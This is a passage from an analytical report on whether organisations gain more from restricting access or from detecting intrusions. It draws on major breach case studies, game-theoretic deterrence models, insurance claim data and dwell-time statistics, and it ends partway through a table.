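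Restriction could have limited the harm even in the SolarWinds attack, where customers had installed a genuine update from a supplier they had reason to trust, because the implant had to contact its controllers over the internet. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in June 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the affected servers would have neutralised the implant, and that some networks set up this way had escaped further harm. It added that not every agency could operate under such a rule.

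The reply succeeds for Equifax and Target. The missing measures were standard advice at the time, and they would have helped even if no one was watching. Both companies had already paid for detection, which failed because they neglected it. A company that lets a certificate lapse or ignores urgent alerts would probably benefit more from isolating its databases from each other than from adding another detector.

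The argument that a breach only shows a missing restriction is less convincing in general, because in hindsight some rule would always have blocked the intruder. A fairer test is whether a competent defender would have adopted that rule beforehand, without disrupting too much work. Microsoft fails this test because it had already planned to retire the key. The State Department does not fail it, because it had no control over Microsoft's keys or the code that checked them. Changing its own users' permissions would not have stopped an intruder with a valid signature, so it would have had to take its email off Microsoft's service. Most Orion customers were in a similar position, although some could have cut the server's outside connections.

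The assume-breach argument is strongest when the restriction that fails is under someone else's control. An organisation that depends on a supplier's software or cloud service can't inspect most of the supplier's defences, let alone repair them, but it can often watch what happens to its own data. This applies to more organisations as they move their systems to outside providers.

Reviewers looking back at a breach can also find missing detectors as easily as missing restrictions. The Cyber Safety Review Board listed an alert for ageing keys and a check for forged tokens among the measures that could have changed the outcome at Microsoft. A critic who counts every missing restriction as evidence for restriction would have to count these missing measures as evidence for detection.

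The second half of the reply is correct that famous cases are not a representative sample. Nobody writes an official report about an attack that a sandbox stopped. Intrusions that staff detect and end within hours rarely make the news, and those that no one ever finds leave no record at all. Breaches become famous when both defences have failed for long enough to allow serious damage. The four cases can show that detection sometimes catches what restriction misses, and how detection fails. We can't estimate p or d from them, so they don't justify spending a particular amount on either defence.

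### What detection is worth after the theft

The marginal-value formula counts only the losses that defenders avoid by interrupting an intruder. Much of detection's benefit in these four cases came later, and some of it would have been useful even if the intruders had already finished and left.

One such benefit is learning what intruders took. According to GAO, Equifax's logs had recorded the intruders' commands, and its staff re-ran the queries on a separate system to see which had returned personal data. This gave a first estimate of 143 million people. The company added 2.5 million after discovering that a query it thought had returned nothing had returned data. In March 2018 it identified another 2.4 million people, some already in the earlier total, whose names and partial driving licence details the intruders had stolen. Without the logs, Equifax would have had to guess who was affected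 or warn everyone in its databases.

Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that Storm-0558 had taken its data on 21 June 2023, and later produced logs showing access from 6 June. Commerce could not check for itself because it had not bought the premium licence and Microsoft had not collected the records. British investigators had the same difficulty.

This benefit comes from keeping records rather than raising alarms. An organisation that can't afford round-the-clock monitoring staff can still store its logs and use them if an outsider reports a breach, as happened at Target and Capital One. The old objection that a clever intruder will erase the logs still applies, and Equifax was lucky that its intruders left them intact. Copying logs to a separate machine that the monitored servers can't alter removes most of this risk, and is itself a form of containment.

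Discovery also allows repair. Within about ten days of confirming that Storm-0558 was forging tokens, Microsoft had fixed the flaw in its token checks and replaced its other signing keys. Those repairs protected every customer of the service, including the great majority whom the group had never attacked. But Microsoft could only repair the flaws it had identified. It had no logs that showed the theft of the key, and nine months later it had confirmed none of its 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained it. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation, that the key had leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It found no such file containing the key, but took six months to correct the account publicly. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work, it was still unknown whether the group had taken other keys.

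Detection probably helped most in these cases by warning others. State's call led Microsoft to 21 more organisations. Microsoft could identify them with high confidence because its own systems no longer used the stolen key once it was cancelled, so any later signature had to be the intruders'. FireEye's published indicators let any Orion customer search its own network, and FireEye worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a shutdown feature in the implant. The shutdown did not remove intruders who had already set up other ways in.

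Warnings fail too. Microsoft sent many of the affected people emails and text messages, but some told the FBI they had ignored the messages as probable spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought his warning looked fraudulent and changed his password without using the link. The FBI eventually arranged to notify every account owner it had identified.

Detection can be worth far more to a group of victims than to any one of them, because one discovery can protect them all. Suppose an intruder is inside 100 organisations, and each has only a 1% chance of noticing. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For the organisation in the earlier worked example, with 50 intrusions a year getting past weak restriction, a detector that catches 1% of them in time would save $60,000 a year and cost $1 million. It would not be worth buying for that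 organisation alone, but it might be for the 100 as a group if a single warning ended the campaign. Assuming independence is optimistic, since an intruder who has learned to avoid a popular detector avoids it everywhere. SolarWinds went unnoticed for nine months even though many organisations could have discovered it, and the one that finally did was unusually well equipped.

An organisation deciding whether to buy detection has little financial reason to consider what its discoveries would save others, and it may even lose by sharing them. Mandia told Congress that fear of lawsuits and a falling share price keeps companies from reporting intrusions quickly, and he asked for legal protection for those that do. To reduce the cost of detection, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies give every customer basic security logs at no extra charge.

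## The case that detection's value depends on its settings and on the other defences

The number of attacks is taken as given in the arguments for restriction and for detection, and in the formula for marginal value, where N is the same whether or not the organisation buys a detector. Since 2002, a small group of researchers who study the economics of information systems has argued that this is a mistake, because potential attackers consider their chances of getting caught.

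The main statement of this position is *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* by Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005). They find that a detector has positive value only if its detection rate exceeds a critical level, which depends on what attackers gain and what they stand to lose. A detector above that level deters attackers, but one below it leaves the firm worse off than having no detector, even if the detector is free.

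### The model, step by step

Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra (2002), in *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture*, describe a firm with three layers of defence.

1. A firewall stops most unauthorised outsiders and, by mistake, some legitimate ones. Employees are already inside and don't pass through it.
2. Some of the people with access are dishonest, and each of them decides whether to attack. An attack gives the attacker a gain of μ and does the firm damage d. (In the formula for marginal value, d was the chance of timely detection. In this section it always means damage.)
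3. A detector raises an alarm on a share q of attacks, and also on some harmless users.
4. The firm decides whom to investigate by hand. Each investigation costs money and uncovers a real attack with probability α, in which case the firm recovers part of the damage.
5. An attacker whom the firm catches pays a penalty of β + γd. The fixed part, β, covers prosecution and disgrace, and γd grows with the damage.

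Suppose the firm investigates every alarm and nobody else. An attack leads to a penalty only if the detector raises an alarm and the investigation succeeds, so the attacker expects to pay q × α × (β + γd). The attacker holds back if this is at least as large as the gain:

q × α × (β + γd) ≥ μ

Dividing both sides by α × (β + γd) gives the lowest detection rate that deters an attack. If μ is 2, α is 0.8 and the penalty, β + γd, is 5, that rate is 2 / (0.8 × 5), or 50%. At a detection rate of 70%, the expected penalty is 2.8, which exceeds the gain of 2, so the attacker stays away. At 40%, the expected penalty is 1.6, so attacking is worthwhile. If the penalty falls to 3, the minimum detection rate rises to 83%. At a penalty of 2.5 it reaches 100%, and below that no detection rate is high enough to deter the attacker.

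### How a free detector can do harm

In *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002) leave out the firewall and value the detector by comparing a firm that has one with a firm that only investigates users at random. The firm and the attackers choose at the same time, each anticipating the other's choice.

In a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of users are dishonest, an attack does $10,000 of damage, and catching the attacker recovers half of it. An investigation costs $200 and catches a real attacker 80% of the time. Investigating an attacker then recovers $4,000 on average, so it pays to investigate a group of users only if more than 5% of them are attacking.

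Without a detector, the attack rate settles at that 5%. At any higher rate the firm would investigate everyone and attacks would stop, but at any lower rate it would stop investigating and attacks would resume. With a penalty of 5, the firm investigates half its users, just enough to make attacking break even. It loses $500 per user, counting damage and investigations.

If the firm adds the detector from the first section, whose detection rate is the false-alarm rate raised to the power 0.25, and sets it to catch 70% of attacks, the false-alarm rate is 24%. Since 70% is above the threshold, the firm can ignore users who raise no alarm. It needs to investigate only 71% of alarms to keep attackers at break-even, and investigating is now worth the cost if at least 5% of *alarms* are real. The attack rate falls to 1.8% of users and the loss falls to $177.

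In this example, the detector cuts losses by almost two-thirds even though 19 out of 20 alarms are false. Precision is low partly because deterrence works and few people attack. An attacker's chance of getting caught is 40% with or without the detector, and the 2005 paper found that this chance stays the same in general. Of the $323 saved per user, only $62 comes from aiming investigations better while attackers behave as before. The other $260 or so comes from fewer attacks.

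If the penalty is only 3, the same detector does harm. Investigating every alarm is no longer enough to deter attacks, so the firm must also investigate some of the users who raised no alarm. Those users are less likely to be attackers, and investigating them is worth $200 each only if the attack rate rises until 5% of them are attacking, at which point 11.8% of all users are attacking.

| Penalty | Detection rate needed to deter | Users attacking, without and with detector | Loss per user without | Loss per user with | Value of detector |
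|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 5% and 1.8% | $500 | $177 | $323 |
| 3 | 83% | 5% and 11.8% | $500 | $906 | −$406 |
| 2 | No rate is enough | 20% and 20% | $1,400 | $1,400 | $0 |

In the last row every dishonest user attacks and investigating everybody is worthwhile, so alarms make no difference. In this model a detector never does harm when people can't be deterred, but it does when the penalty is large enough to influence attackers and the detection rate is too low.

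A detector can have negative value only if the firm cannot commit to a policy in advance. Without that commitment, the firm won't ignore a harmful detector, because a user who sets off an alarm is more worth investigating than one who doesn't, and attackers know the firm will reason this way. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, make the general point with an employer who may inspect a worker and who does better by committing to a level of inspection first.

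With a penalty of 3, a firm without the detector could deter everyone by credibly promising to investigate 83% of users, at a cost of $167 per user. With the detector, it could promise to check every alarm and 44% of the other users, for $116, so the detector would save about $50 per user instead of doing harm. A written policy or a contract with an outside monitoring team might make the promise credible, provided attackers found out about it. The negative result is therefore much less worrying for a firm that investigates by fixed rules than for one that decides case by case.

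### What restriction does to the detector's value

Better restriction would lower the share of users who are dishonest, but Cavusoglu and colleagues find that over a wide range this doesn't change the detector's value. Without a detector, in the example with a penalty of 5, cutting the dishonest share from 20% to 10% leaves the attack rate at 5%, because each remaining dishonest user attacks twice as often. This seems doubtful as a prediction about real people, who probably don't attack more often because fewer of their colleagues are dishonest.

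Once the dishonest share falls below 5%, the firm without a detector stops investigating, and further restriction reduces both its losses and the value of the detector. At 4%, the detector saves $223 per user. Below about 1.8%, it saves nothing at that setting, because too few of its alarms are real to make investigating them worthwhile. So restriction eventually replaces detection in this model, as in the simpler calculation with N fixed.

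Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Cavusoglu (2009), in *Configuration of and Interaction Between Information Security Technologies*, treat restriction more realistically, as something that also hinders useful work. In their model, a firm is deciding whether to give outside partners access to its network, and a stricter firewall keeps out more attackers but also more partners. They find that if the firewall and the intrusion detection system are badly configured, a firm can lose by having both even when it would gain from either one alone. With the best settings this never happens, and the two tools are either substitutes or complements.

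The working paper behind that article, by Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, gives an example in which only a tenth of outsiders are legitimate. The best firewall on its own stops 54.8% of illegitimate outsiders and 13.4% of legitimate ones. With a detector behind it, the best firewall is looser and stops 49.4% and 9.5% of these groups. With or without the firewall, the best detection rate is 80%, which is the deterrence threshold. A firm could therefore set the detector first and then loosen the firewall accordingly.

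By their figures, the detector is worth 0.99 per user on its own and 0.80 behind the firewall, compared with 50 for an ordinary legitimate user. The detector and the firewall are therefore only mild substitutes. Part of the detector's value is that it allows access for partners whom the stricter firewall would have turned away. A study that counted only breaches would not count this benefit.

If the firm instead leaves the firewall set to stop 86% of illegitimate outsiders and 60% of legitimate ones, the firewall alone still gains the firm 0.22 per user. But adding the detector deters some of the attacks, so turning away that many legitimate outsiders is no longer worthwhile, and the firewall loses the firm 0.11. This is the conflict in the 2009 paper, and the remedy is to loosen the firewall rather than remove the detector.

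A firewall and a detector can be complements only for a firm that would shut out all outsiders if it had neither. With only a detector, such a firm monitors just its employees. Adding a firewall lets it admit some partners, which gives the detector more people to deter. For a firm that would otherwise let everyone in, the firewall reduces the number of people the detector monitors, so the two are substitutes. If outside access is worth very little, as Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu suggest for military systems, the firm should keep outsiders out and use the detector on insiders.

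### Choosing the settings

Firms often choose a detector's settings by decision theory. They estimate how likely an attack is, treat that estimate as fixed, and pick the setting with the lowest expected cost. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compare this with game theory, which also accounts for how attackers will respond to each setting. They find that game theory usually gives lower costs, because decision theory tends to set the detector too high or too low.

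Both errors appear in the example above. A manager who takes the 5% attack rate as fixed would choose a detection rate of 63%. If the penalty is 5, this is stricter than necessary. The firm loses $130 per user, compared with $65 at the 50% threshold, which produces far fewer false alarms. If the penalty is 3, 63% is too low to deter attacks. The firm loses $842 per user, compared with $296 at the 83% threshold and $500 with no detector.

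Cavusoglu and Raghunathan concede that game theory needs figures for what each attacker gains and fears, which are hard to get. Decision theory needs only the probability of attack, which is easier to estimate. They also find that decision theory does as well as game theory or better when the two methods recommend similar settings.

The managers can also learn. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, study spending on security rather than detector settings. They find that the gap between the methods shrinks over time if the firm updates its estimate of attackers' effort, at a rate that depends on how it learns. Simply adopting last year's attack rate can lead to more attacks, so a quiet year is weak evidence that a firm can safely use a less sensitive detector. In the example with a penalty of 5, a detection rate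 of 63% brings the attack rate down to 1.3%. If the manager then chooses the cheapest setting for 1.3%, the detection rate drops to about 40%, below the threshold, and attacks rise to 7.8%.

Van Binsbergen and Marx think the contrast between decision analysis and game theory is overdrawn. If the firm moves first and attackers can see what it has done, a decision analyst can include the attackers' best response in the decision tree and get the same answer as a game theorist. They also found an error in the proof in a 2004 article by Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, and showed that when the firm commits first, nobody attacks in equilibrium. They agree that the methods differ when both sides choose at once, because one pass through a decision tree can't solve that problem. With either method, a firm needs to consider how attackers will respond before it changes a setting.

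### Whether attackers behave this way

The models assume that attackers know the detector's settings. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu let outsiders be uncertain about the settings, but still assume that outsiders' guesses are right on average. An intruder who doesn't know a detector exists can't be deterred by it. For example, there is no sign that the State Department's detection rule discouraged Storm-0558 from trying.

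The penalty is an even bigger problem, because foreign intelligence officers and many criminals have little reason to fear prosecution, and it is unclear whether an AI model can be deterred at all. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu accept that a detector is less valuable if penalties are hard to enforce. The general pattern of their results held when they reran the model with a lower penalty for outsiders than for insiders, but outsiders still faced some penalty in that version. Counting lost access or the need to replace exposed tools as a penalty would extend the argument to spies, but nobody has estimated how large such a penalty is.

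The model also treats the gain μ as fixed, on the grounds that hackers in 2002 were mostly motivated by curiosity, status or mischief. Because the penalty grows with damage but the gain does not, the model implies that attackers are easier to deter from the most damaging attacks. For a thief or an extortionist, the gain grows with the damage too, so the implication could easily reverse. The model also assumes that both sides know the expected damage, an assumption that Cavusoglu and colleagues say "carries a great amount of uncertainty".

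A further assumption is that an investigation costs the same and succeeds as often however many alarms there are. In the firewall example, the recommended detector flags 64% of harmless users. It's hard to believe that investigators would stay equally careful with that many alarms, when staff at Target ignored a handful of urgent ones. If α falls as alarms increase, the threshold the firm is trying to reach rises as it sets its detector to raise more alarms.

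The models also describe one firm at a time. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu cite Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2006), who found that a security measure has a stronger effect when attackers can compare targets and move to weaker ones. This makes detection more valuable to the firm that buys it, but part of the gain comes from diverting attacks to other firms.

The models' results come from algebra and invented numbers, not from data on real breaches. The closest test of the theory is a laboratory experiment described in a later paper, *Learning About the Effects of Alert Uncertainty in Attack and Defend Decisions* (Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues, 2020). In the experiment, 100 pairs of people played attacker and defender for 100 rounds. An attacker gained 10 points if the defender did nothing and lost 5 if the defender acted. Some pairs had no detector, while others had one that was right 10%, 50% or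 90% of the time.

With these payoffs the deterrence threshold is 67%. The theory predicts that people attack in 20% of rounds without a detector and in about 3% with the 90% accurate one, but the attack rates were similar in all conditions. (Elsewhere in the same article, Aggarwal and colleagues write that attackers did hold back when alerts were 90% accurate, which is hard to reconcile with their results.) A new experiment with 68 pairs, in which the detector worked in only half the rounds, also found similar attack rates at every level of accuracy.

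The defenders did respond to the detector, acting in 63% of rounds without one and only 29% with the accurate one. The theory predicts this fall, but it also relies on attackers holding back. Volunteers playing for points differ from criminals facing prison, so the result is far from decisive, but it counts against a theory that attributes most of detection's value to deterrence.

Field experiments have tested whether warnings discourage real intruders. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects* reports two experiments in which researchers set up 86 and then 502 computers for intruders to break into, and showed some intruders a warning banner once they were in. Across 1,058 intrusions in the first experiment and 3,768 in the second, the banner shortened intrusions but didn't make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to which crime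 programmes work, rates such banners "Ineffective" after reviewing several trials. A banner doesn't raise the actual chance of getting caught, so these trials test whether intruders respond to a threat, rather than to a detector. Shorter intrusions could still reduce losses, but the models leave out this effect because their attackers only choose whether to attack.

*Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, a later paper by David Maimon and co-authors, describes an experiment that used 300 internet addresses at a large American university. Warnings reduced the number of harmful commands from intruders who had broken in as ordinary users, but not from those with administrator rights. If detectors deter intruders in the same way, least privilege would make deterrence more effective because fewer intruders would have administrator rights.

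## Whether organisations with detection suffer fewer losses

Insurers know which firms filed claims and have often asked those firms about their defences. In their records, firms with detection have fewer incidents than firms without it. It is much less clear how much of that gap detection causes, or how much would remain among firms that already restrict access well.

### Eighteen studies of real organisations

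Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, set out to rank security measures by how well they work. They accepted a study only if it used data from real systems facing real attackers, compared security measures, and measured an outcome that mattered to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. A test of how many viruses an antivirus program recognises would not qualify. Eighteen studies passed, 11 from industry and seven from academia. Because the studies used different methods, Woods and Seymour looked for measures that repeatedly came near the top, rather than comparing effect sizes between studies.

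Woods and Seymour ranked reducing the attack surface first in importance and prompt patching second. The attack surface is the parts of a network that an attacker can reach and exploit, and hardening is the main way to reduce it. Monitoring was also associated with fewer claims and less costly breaches, but they judged it less important than the other two.

There is little evidence for ranking monitoring third. Most of the studies scanned networks from outside, which can reveal an open port or an unpatched server but not a SOC. The evidence on monitoring therefore all came from questionnaires, while most of the evidence for patching came from other studies. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan asked firms about both, and its figures for fast patching and for having a SOC are identical. Woods and Seymour themselves warn that researchers tend to study whatever is easy to measure.

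Woods and Seymour's ranking also doesn't directly compare restriction with detection. Patching repairs flaws rather than restricting access, and hardening counts as least privilege only where it removes access. Managing who has access to what is closer to least privilege, but only two of the studies covered it. They report no separate result for containment.

Most of the industry studies come from companies with something to sell, and none had academic peer review. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the results favour careful maintenance, which is hard to sell, over products. This is a reasonable argument for trusting the results on hardening and patching, but not for trusting the favourable results on endpoint security and SOCs, which many companies sell. However, a broker has less at stake in those results than a monitoring company does.

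### Claims and questionnaires

For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the company matched its clients' answers to a long security questionnaire with a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted notices of incidents that caused no insured loss as well as paid claims. For each yes-or-no question, it calculated:

ratio = share of "no" firms with an incident ÷ share of "yes" firms with an incident

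A ratio of 2 means that firms without the measure had incidents twice as often. Overall, 9.6% of firms had an incident. If that rate also holds for the firms that answered each question, the ratios imply the incident rates in the last two columns below.

| Measure | Type | Ratio | Firms that have it | Incident rate with it | Incident rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings | Hardening | 5.58 | 96% | 8% | 45% |
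| Managing administrator privileges on individual computers | Least privilege | 2.92 | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Advanced endpoint security, an early form of EDR | Detection | 2.23 | 82% | 8% | 18% |
| Basic SOC, in-house or outsourced | Detection | 2.19 | 88% | 8% | 18% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | Patching | 2.19 | 24% | 5% | 11% |
| Network intrusion detection | Detection | 1.67 | 88% | 9% | 15% |
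| Fuller SOC, staffed around the clock | Detection | 1.56 | 85% | 9% | 14% |

At face value, detection works well, since firms with endpoint security had fewer than half as many incidents as firms without it. Managing administrator privileges was associated with a somewhat larger difference, but only about a third of firms did it, and they probably had better security in other ways too.

The figure for hardening is much higher than the others, but it depends on the 4% of firms that answered no. If 1,000 firms had answered, about 40 would have lacked hardening, and about 18 of those would have had an incident. With numbers that small, the 95% uncertainty range for the ratio would run from about 3.7 to 8.3. A bigger problem is that the 40 would be unusual firms. The question was whether the firm had tools that automatically enforce and reapply its settings, and a firm without any in 2021 probably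 had many other weaknesses. The ratio also doesn't show what further hardening would do for the other 96%.

Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying the ratios for different measures, because it considered each measure in isolation and firms that have one tend to have the others. Each ratio therefore already includes some of the benefit of the other measures, and multiplying would count that benefit several times. For example, multiplying the ratios for hardening, administrator privileges, endpoint security, a basic SOC and network intrusion detection would suggest that a firm with all five is 133 times less likely to have an incident.

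A useless product can get a good ratio this way. Suppose there are 1,000 well-run firms, 4% of which have an incident each year, and 1,000 badly run firms, 20% of which do. Suppose also that EDR has no effect, but 90% of the well-run firms have bought it and only 40% of the badly run ones. Then 116 of the 1,300 firms with EDR have an incident, or 8.9%, compared with 124 of the 700 without it, or 17.7%. The ratio is 2.0, not far below the real 2.23. If firms bought an equally useless SOC in the same pattern, its ratio would also be 2.0, and multiplying the two ratios would wrongly suggest that EDR and the SOC together reduce incidents fourfold.

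### Signs that the firms differ in other ways

This problem is called confounding, where something else about the firms, such as how well they are run, affects both whether they have a defence and whether they have incidents. Marsh McLennan's figures show several signs of it.

Firms that required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) for administrators had incidents about 18% more often than firms that didn't (a ratio of 0.85). Marsh McLennan treats this as no discernible effect, and the difference may be due to chance. The requirement is unlikely to cause incidents, but firms that attract more attacks may be quicker to adopt it.

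Fixing critical flaws within a week has a ratio of 1.57, compared with 2.19 for fixing the less serious "high-severity" flaws that quickly. The less serious flaws presumably don't matter more, so the higher ratio probably reflects the unusual discipline of firms that fix even those within a week.

The two SOC figures are hard to reconcile. By Marsh McLennan's numbers, firms without a basic SOC had about 23% of all incidents, and firms without the fuller SOC had about 22%. The second group should include everyone in the first, plus firms with only a basic SOC, so its share should be at least as large. Rounding can explain part of the discrepancy, and some firms may have skipped or misread a question. Whatever the cause, the gap between 2.19 and 1.56 is not evidence that a basic SOC works better than one staffed around the clock.

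Other studies have the same problem. Woods and Seymour cite one in which 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help victims restore files, so the most likely explanation is that better-prepared firms have working backups as well.

Confounding can also make detection look worse than it is. Financial firms invest in the leading defences but still have many incidents, because attackers target them more. Incidents also increase with size. In a study of web-hosting companies that Woods and Seymour describe, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Large firms are more likely to have a SOC, so in a simple comparison the SOC can appear to cause incidents that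 are due to size. Firms with detection also report intrusions that others don't notice. Nobody knows whether these biases are larger or smaller than the ones that make detection look better.

Counting incidents also misses much of the purpose of detection. If defenders stop an intruder within an hour but the firm still notifies its insurer, Marsh McLennan's method gives that incident the same weight as a disaster. The method therefore leaves out most of r, the term in the marginal value formula for the share of the loss that defenders avoid. IBM's annual study does measure the cost of breaches, and Woods and Seymour report that all four kinds of monitoring in its 2023 edition were associated with cheaper breaches. But the study doesn't measure how often incidents happen, and it is no less open to confounding.

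Woods and Seymour also found that a security measure can protect a whole organisation less than it protects a single account. Microsoft's researchers found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk to an individual account by 99%, but in Marsh McLennan's data, firms that used it broadly had a ratio of only 1.44. Patchy coverage is one possible reason, since an intruder needs only one account without multi-factor authentication. The same probably applies to EDR, which may stop nearly every attack on a protected computer in a laboratory test but doesn't protect the computers that lack it.

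### The 2025 update

Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports a newer comparison. It used answers from thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Hardening again ranks first, followed by EDR, logging and monitoring, staff training, and incident planning.

Managing administrator privileges ranked second in 2023 but is not in the new top five, so two kinds of detection now rank above the measure closest to least privilege. This is some evidence that organisations should not always spend on restriction first. But the 2023 list ranked single questions and the new one ranks broader groups of measures, so the change in rank may come from the grouping.

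Marsh also found that each 25-point rise in the share of workstations and laptops with EDR was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If that pattern held from no coverage to full coverage, the likelihood would fall by 34% in total, a ratio of about 1.5. That is well below the 2.23 for endpoint security in 2023, and probably closer to the truth, because it reflects how widely firms deployed EDR, not just whether they bought it. It still doesn't isolate the effect of EDR, because a firm can install EDR on every computer only if it knows which computers it has, and that knowledge also helps with patching and hardening.

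Marsh's finding on incident planning is a useful check on all these figures. Firms that rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a material incident. Rehearsing may help a firm limit the damage, but it can't do much to stop an intruder from getting in. Marsh's explanation is that planning encourages good security habits and stronger controls, which means that firms that rehearse are better run in general. If good management can account for most of the 13% difference, it could also account for a good part of the 10% difference associated with each step in EDR coverage.

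### A comparison of four groups

*Proactive Security*, Matsukawa's study for the security company Trend Micro, comes closest to comparing organisations with restriction, detection, both and neither. It covers 190 organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees, some of which had bought the company's managed detection and response (MDR) service. Matsukawa also divided them by an "exposure index", which scores unpatched flaws, weak settings and systems reachable from the internet on a scale from 0 to 100. Organisations above the average of 56.7 counted as highly exposed.

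The table shows how many organisations in each group suffered damage in 2024. The uncertainty ranges are calculated from Matsukawa's counts. A negative number means more damage with MDR.

| | With MDR | Without MDR | Reduction with MDR | 95% uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low exposure | 6 of 45 (13%) | 12 of 44 (27%) | 14 points | −3 to 30 points |
| High exposure | 24 of 47 (51%) | 29 of 54 (54%) | 3 points | −16 to 21 points |

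MDR made no statistically significant difference in either row, or in all 190 organisations together, where the damage rate was 33% with it and 42% without. Low exposure made a large difference whether or not an organisation had MDR. (For organisations without MDR, Matsukawa's table gives the risk at low exposure as 0.41 times the risk at high exposure. The counts give 0.51, which is a smaller effect but still a significant one.)

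Matsukawa concludes that MDR appears to work better when exposure is low. Together, MDR and low exposure reduce damage by 11 points more than the sum of their separate effects, which would make them complements. But the uncertainty range for this difference is about −14 to 36 points, so they could instead be substitutes. A study would need about 130 organisations in each low-exposure group, three times as many as Matsukawa had, for an 80% chance of confirming even the 14-point reduction.

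Trend Micro also measured damage with its own detectors. It counted an organisation as damaged if the software raised at least one alarm in 2024 that it classed as data theft or disruption, however minor. By this measure, 37% of organisations were damaged that year, about four times the incident rate in Marsh McLennan's data. The organisations and years differ, but the gap suggests that many of these alarms were false or involved little loss. An organisation would still count as damaged if an MDR team stopped a theft after a few files, so the study could easily understate the benefit of MDR.

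All 190 organisations already used Trend Micro's detection software on their computers, email and networks, so the study has no group without detection. Some organisations without MDR may also have had capable teams of their own, so the study tests what an outside team adds to detection software. Matsukawa did not adjust for industry, region or size, and notes that organisations that expect serious attacks, such as government agencies, are more likely to buy MDR.

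Low exposure is also different from least privilege. An organisation can patch every server and close every unneeded port while giving all its staff access to every file. The index mostly measures how easily an intruder can get in, whereas least privilege and containment limit what the intruder can do afterwards. Matsukawa suggests that attacks move more slowly where exposure is low, which gives defenders more time to respond. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure attack speed. The two exposure groups also had fairly similar average scores, 53 and 60, so it would be surprising if that difference alone explained why one group had two and a half times the damage of the other.

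Even if MDR caused the whole 14-point reduction, whether to buy it would depend on what an incident costs, and the break-even estimates vary so widely that they are of little use for setting a budget. At low exposure, a service costing $100,000 a year would break even if each case of damage it prevented would have cost about $720,000. At the favourable end of the uncertainty range, $330,000 would be enough, and at the other end MDR would never pay for itself. At high exposure, the central break-even estimate is about $3.8 million.

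### Experiments that vary the defences

Security practitioners' opinions don't settle the ranking either. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, asked 30 practitioners to rate 20 standard controls, and each control received effective ratings from a majority. Limiting administrator privileges was the only control whose most common rating was "very effective". Log monitoring received 20 positive ratings and one negative. But one participant mentioned logs that nobody looks into, and another said that when controls fail, it is usually because several have failed at once. Both comments are reasons to test defences in combination.

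An experiment can avoid confounding because the researchers decide who gets which defence. In *Layering Boundary Protections*, Johnson and Benzinger (2000) studied a series of defensive layers at the edge of a test system, built for a US military research programme. Protection against outside attacks tended to increase with the number of layers, although attackers often had ways around them. Johnson and Benzinger thought their data gave only "limited corroboration" to the idea that more layers give more protection.

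More recently, Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues (2023) proposed estimating the risk of a break-in by experiment instead of from past incidents. They would use practice networks and capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into prepared systems to find hidden tokens. *Control effectiveness* (Erola, Axon and colleagues, 2021) had already used a capture-the-flag study to examine security controls. Researchers can find enough skilled attackers for such experiments, since Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues had more than 130 professionals attack a network in a controlled experiment on deceiving intruders.

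An experiment to measure how much detection adds to restriction could randomly assign attackers to four copies of one network, with restriction, detection, both or neither. It could estimate how often attackers get past restriction, how often defenders catch them in time, and how much of the loss this prevents. It would probably overestimate how often defenders catch attackers, because the defenders would know that an attack was coming. Staff who watch for alarms all year are likely to be less alert, and Target's staff did not react even to urgent alarms. No such experiment can show how many attacks a firm will face or what a successful one will cost it.

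An insurer could get better evidence by running a trial among its own customers. It could choose firms that already restrict access well, pay for MDR at a randomly selected half, and compare the claims. If 9.6% of the firms without MDR had an incident each year, the trial would need about 450 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming that MDR halves the rate, or about 2,100 to confirm a reduction of a quarter. Marsh already has questionnaires from thousands of organisations, so a trial of this size is feasible for a large broker or a group of insurers. Measuring the money saved would take more firms, because a few very large claims can outweigh hundreds of small ones.

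## Whether intrusions are noticed in time

Insurance data show which firms had incidents, but not whether defenders noticed in time to limit the damage. The most widely quoted evidence on that is dwell time, the number of days between an intrusion and its detection. Investigators estimate it afterwards from the earliest trace of the intruder they can find, so the true figure may be longer if the oldest logs have expired.

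*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's breach-investigation business Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median time from intrusion to detection (dwell time) was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Victims found 52% of the intrusions themselves, outsiders such as the police or security companies reported 34%, and the attackers announced the other 14%, usually in a ransom note.

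| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Median if the victim noticed | Median if someone else told the victim | Share that victims noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
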